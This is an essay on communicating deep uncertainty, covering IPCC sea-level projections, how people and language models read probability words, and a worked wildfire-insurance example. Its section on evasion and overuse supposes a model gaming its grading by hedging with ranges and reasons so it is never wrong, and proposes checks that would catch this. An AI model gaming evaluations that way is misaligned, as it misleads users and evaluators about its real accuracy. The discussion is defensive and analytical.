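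The first three reports, from 1990 to 2001, treated a large contribution from Antarctica within a century as improbable. In 2007, after observations that the models couldn't explain, the authors wrote that they could not assess the likelihood of faster ice loss. They gave no best estimate or likely range. Their table showed the spread of model results and was labeled as excluding rapid changes in ice flow. Some scientists called this courageous, and others thought leaving out only some of the ice processes would confuse people. Kopp and colleagues suspect that some users planned only for the numbers in the table.

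The 2013 report again gave a likely range, with a caveat that a collapse of parts of the Antarctic ice sheet could add up to several tenths of a meter. Kopp and colleagues looked at five regional assessments that relied on these figures and had no IPCC author on the team. The IPCC authors meant the range to have a probability of about 66%. Four of the five teams took it to be 90%, and the fifth took it to be at least 66%. Four teams allowed for extra ice loss, but only one gave the caveat as a reason. Five cases is a small sample, but it suggests that people reuse figures more often than the caveats attached to them.

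So in 2021 the IPCC put the uncertainty into the figures and tables. It took several probability distributions, from different ways of modeling the ice, and reported the outer bounds. Suppose the middle two-thirds of the distribution runs from 0.5 to 0.9 meters under one method and from 0.6 to 1.4 under another. The combined range is 0.5 to 1.4 meters, and under either method the outcome has at least about a two-thirds chance of falling inside it. The more the methods' results differ, the wider the range.

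The summary's main graph also has a dashed line for a "low-likelihood, high-impact storyline" in which ice shelves break up early. According to the accompanying text, quoted by RealClimate (2021), a blog by climate scientists, a rise approaching 2 meters by 2100 under very high emissions "cannot be ruled out due to deep uncertainty in ice sheet processes". The Met Office's *Past and future sea level rise* tells the public more plainly that scientists know a larger rise is possible but can't currently say how likely it is.

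"Low-likelihood" is an unfortunate label, because the IPCC's definition covers outcomes whose probability is low *or not well known*. A reader who hasn't seen the definition will probably take the label to mean that the probability is small. Kopp and colleagues say that more study is needed to find out whether the new presentation works better.

For some questions, even a wide single range is misleading. Projections of sea level rise by 2300 under very high emissions run from 1.7 to 6.3 meters with most methods, and from 9.5 to 16.2 meters with a model in which tall ice cliffs collapse under their own weight. A compromise of about 8 meters would fall outside both ranges. A forecaster should describe the two scenarios and explain what separates them.

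### How readers respond to doubt

Probability words are a poor way to convey any of this. Juanchich (2020) reports that some people take "unlikely" to mean a 5% chance and others a 50% chance. Lay readers in 24 countries took the IPCC's terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and they came closer to the intended meanings when a numerical range appeared beside each word. Budescu (2016) proposed that the IPCC always print the range and let authors narrow it when the evidence allows, for example by writing "Likely (65%–75%)".

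The wording of a probability also affects which reasons people think of. According to *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, people asked to complete "It is unlikely there will be a flood, because…" give reasons against a flood, while people asked to complete "There is a chance of flood, because…" give reasons for one. An adviser who calls a disaster "unlikely" may therefore discourage precautions more than one who describes the same odds as "a small chance".

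Many experts fear that readers will trust them less if they admit doubt. In experiments published in 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues found that readers trusted a figure only slightly less when it came with a numerical range. Trust fell more when the text said in words that the true figure might be higher or lower. This supports giving ranges, but the experiments used figures about existing facts, such as unemployment. Giving a range around a measurement admits less doubt than saying that an old record no longer applies.

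People can act differently when a language model expresses doubt. In a 2024 study by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, participants answered medical questions with the help of a simulated AI search engine. When it wrote "I'm not sure, but…", they agreed with its answers less often and got more questions right. The impersonal "It's not clear, but…" had a weaker effect.

*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) cites earlier work in which longer explanations made users more confident in a model's answer whether or not it was right. A careful paragraph about uncertainty could therefore make a reader more confident in any number it contains.

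### What "unlikely" means to a model

Petridis and colleagues asked 19 models what percentage they associate with each of eleven probability expressions, and compared the answers with averages from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people but gave most of them higher percentages. "Possible" averaged about 51% for models and 37% for people, and most models rated "unlikely" and "improbable" as more probable than people do. If one of those models uses "unlikely" for the probability it gave in the test, readers will assume a smaller chance than the model's estimate. The test used isolated words, so it doesn't show how models use them in real answers.

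They also gave each model a number, asked for a word to describe it, and later asked what number the word stood for. GPT-5.5's answers were off by 4.5 points on average. Four small models had average errors above 25 points, which is the average error from always answering 50.

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, report a much larger mismatch in the opposite direction. They assigned each expression the score that best predicted whether GPT-4o's answers containing it were correct. "Very likely" got 0.355, compared with 0.853 for people, and "likely" got zero. But these scores describe how accurate the answers were, and a model can use "very likely" to express 85% confidence and still be overconfident. The scores also may not be probabilities, because every GPT-4o score in the comparison is a multiple of 1/31, as expected if they were positions in a ranking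 of 32 expressions.

How much uncertainty a model expresses can also depend on the role it is given, even when the questions stay the same. In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) asked six commercial models the same 250 trivia questions in different roles, such as an employee trying to impress a boss or a citizen addressing a monarch. With a neutral prompt, most models expressed uncertainty in one form or not at all. When the roles involved a strict hierarchy, they almost always expressed it, often in both words and numbers.

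Ulmer and colleagues also reviewed 53 papers on how models express uncertainty and found that 61% of the methods produced only numbers. They think models should use words consistently, explain *why* they are uncertain, and adapt to the user. The explanation matters most for deep uncertainty, because without it a reader can't tell a missing reference class from an ordinary coin toss. Adapting to the user should change a model's advice but not its account of the evidence. A 2019 IPCC special report, for example, advised people with a low tolerance for risk to look beyond the likely range, but it showed everyone the same projections.

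Developers' instructions can work against giving such reasons. OpenAI's first Model Spec, a 2024 document on how its models should behave, ranked a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This ranking makes sense for trivia, but it gives no guidance on a forecast that no longer has a basis, and it doesn't distinguish an empty hedge from a well-argued one.

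### A wildfire estimate, written three ways

Suppose an insurer covers homes in a forested district and has $100 million in reserves. It asks a model how likely it is that next year's wildfire losses will exceed that amount. After adjusting for inflation, losses did so in 2 of the past 40 years. Over that time, builders have put up many more homes at the edge of the forest, and the summers have become drier. The shortest answer is a bare probability:

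> There is a 5% chance that losses will exceed $100 million next year.

The economist Charles Manski calls this kind of precision "incredible certitude". Even if nothing had changed, two bad years in 40 would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 15%, at 90% confidence. The reader also can't tell that the figure comes from a time with fewer homes and wetter summers. The opposite failure is an empty hedge:

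> Wildfire losses are hard to predict, and past losses may not reflect future conditions. Actual losses could be higher or lower than expected.

All of this would be just as true of any other district in any other year, so it doesn't help the insurer decide what to do.

A better answer starts with how much of the old record the insurer can still use. The insurer can partly correct for the new homes by multiplying each past loss by the ratio of the current number of homes to the number in that year. Suppose the adjusted losses exceed $100 million in 5 of the 40 years, or 12.5%. This correction assumes that the new homes burn as easily as the old ones and stand in similar places.

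The drier summers are harder to correct for. Three of those five years fell in the last ten, a rate of 30%. But if five bad years were scattered at random over 40, at least three would fall in the last ten about 9% of the time, so this could be bad luck. A neighboring district that has always had dry summers passed the same limit in 20% of years, though its forest is different. Each figure comes from a defensible reference class with a known weakness. In such cases, Manski advises reporting the range that follows from weak assumptions, then showing which stronger assumptions would narrow it. Here the range is 12.5% to 30%, and the insurer can use the lower end only if it assumes that the last decade was bad luck.

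None of these classes includes a kind of fire the district has never had. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) call the habit of inferring future risks only from past ones the Lucretius problem. As a partial remedy, they point to a US terrorism insurance program that makes insurers estimate their losses from a precisely described hypothetical attack, in which a car bomb spreads radioactive cesium in Atlanta. They propose that one group write such scenarios and a separate group of underwriters estimate the damage and the odds.

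The insurer could describe a fire that spreads from house to house through a new estate of 1,500 homes. If half of them burned, at $400,000 each, the loss would be $300 million. The insurer can work this out without knowing how often such fires happen. Underwriters could add a probability, as Carpenter and colleagues suggest, but the statement should make clear that the probability is a judgment with no record of similar fires to support it.

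The insurer also needs to know what to do. Suppose a bad year would leave it $100 million short. It could do nothing, pay $4 million a year to clear brush, which halves the chance of a bad year, or pay $18 million a year for insurance that covers the whole shortfall. The average yearly costs, in millions of dollars, are:

| Chance of a bad year | Do nothing | Clear brush | Full insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
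| 5% (old record) | 5 | 6.5 | 18 |
| 12.5% (record with today's homes) | 12.5 | 10.25 | 18 |
| 20% (neighboring district) | 20 | 14 | 18 |
| 30% (last ten years) | 30 | 19 | 18 |

Clearing brush is at most $1.5 million worse than the best option whichever reference class turns out to be right, while each of the other options can be at least $12 million worse.

The last part of the answer is what would make a single probability usable again. Waiting for more bad years is slow. Five years without one would favor a rate of 12.5% over one of 30% by only about 3 to 1. Small fires are more common, so a fire simulation that correctly predicted where recent small fires spread would give the insurer better evidence sooner. The whole statement might read:

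> We suggest planning for a 13% to 30% chance that losses will exceed $100 million next year. Losses exceeded that in 2 of the past 40 years, but that record is out of date because there are now more homes near the forest and the summers are drier. With today's homes, it would have happened in 5 of those years (13%), including 3 of the last 10 (30%). The recent cluster could be bad luck, and the record is too short to tell. This range leaves out a fire that spreads from house to house through the new estate, which could cost about $300 million. That has never happened here, so there is no past rate to use. Across the whole range, clearing brush is either the cheapest option or within $1 million a year of it. It may not stop a fire inside the estate, so we suggest asking separately what insurance against one would cost. A fire simulation that passes a test on recent small fires would narrow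 the range.

The range and the unlisted fire are in the main text because the IPCC's experience suggests that readers drop caveats placed elsewhere. The counts let readers check the percentages or argue for a different reference class.

### If the reader needs one number

Budget decisions often don't require a precise probability, though many readers will say that they can't put a range into a budget. In this example, clearing brush beats doing nothing when the chance of a bad year is above 8%, and it beats full insurance when the chance is below 28%. The insurer only has to decide whether the chance is above or below each threshold. A subjectivist could fairly say that the insurer reveals a probability between 8% and 28% by clearing brush, but that is still a range.

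If a form has room for only one figure, the model can enter 20% and label it a planning figure. Similarly, California's 2018 sea-level guidance told planners with little aversion to risk to use the 83rd percentile of the projections, and those with an extreme aversion to use a high-end scenario with no assigned probability. A planning figure depends on how much risk the planner will accept as well as on what scientists believe. For the same reason, an insurer might sensibly buy full insurance if a $100 million shortfall would ruin it, even though full insurance costs more on average at most of these rates.

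### Evasion and overuse

A forecaster who is allowed to answer with a range and a list of reasons can use them to avoid ever being wrong. Scoring can't fully prevent this, since no single score always makes the honest range the best one to report. But a grader can check whether the model counted the bad years correctly and whether the arithmetic behind its recommended choice is right. The grader can also delete the new homes from the prompt and see whether the model drops that reason and moves its range, since an empty hedge would stay the same. A test that gives credit only for right answers will reward neither an honest statement of uncertainty nor an empty hedge.

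Overusing the warning is the more serious problem in practice. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 questions follow a change that has made past rates useless, and a model gives its long warning on 45 of them. If it gives the same warning on 10% of the other 950, only about a third of its warnings will be justified, and users will reasonably start to skip them. If it gives the warning on 2% of the other 950, about 70% will be justified. Because such changes are uncommon, reducing false alarms matters more than catching the last few cases.

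Mastrandrea and colleagues' guidance for the IPCC is to present low-confidence findings only in areas of major concern, and to explain carefully why they are included. A model could follow the same rule by giving the full statement only when the old record probably no longer applies and the difference could change the user's decision. It should just give a percentage to someone who asks whether to pack an umbrella.
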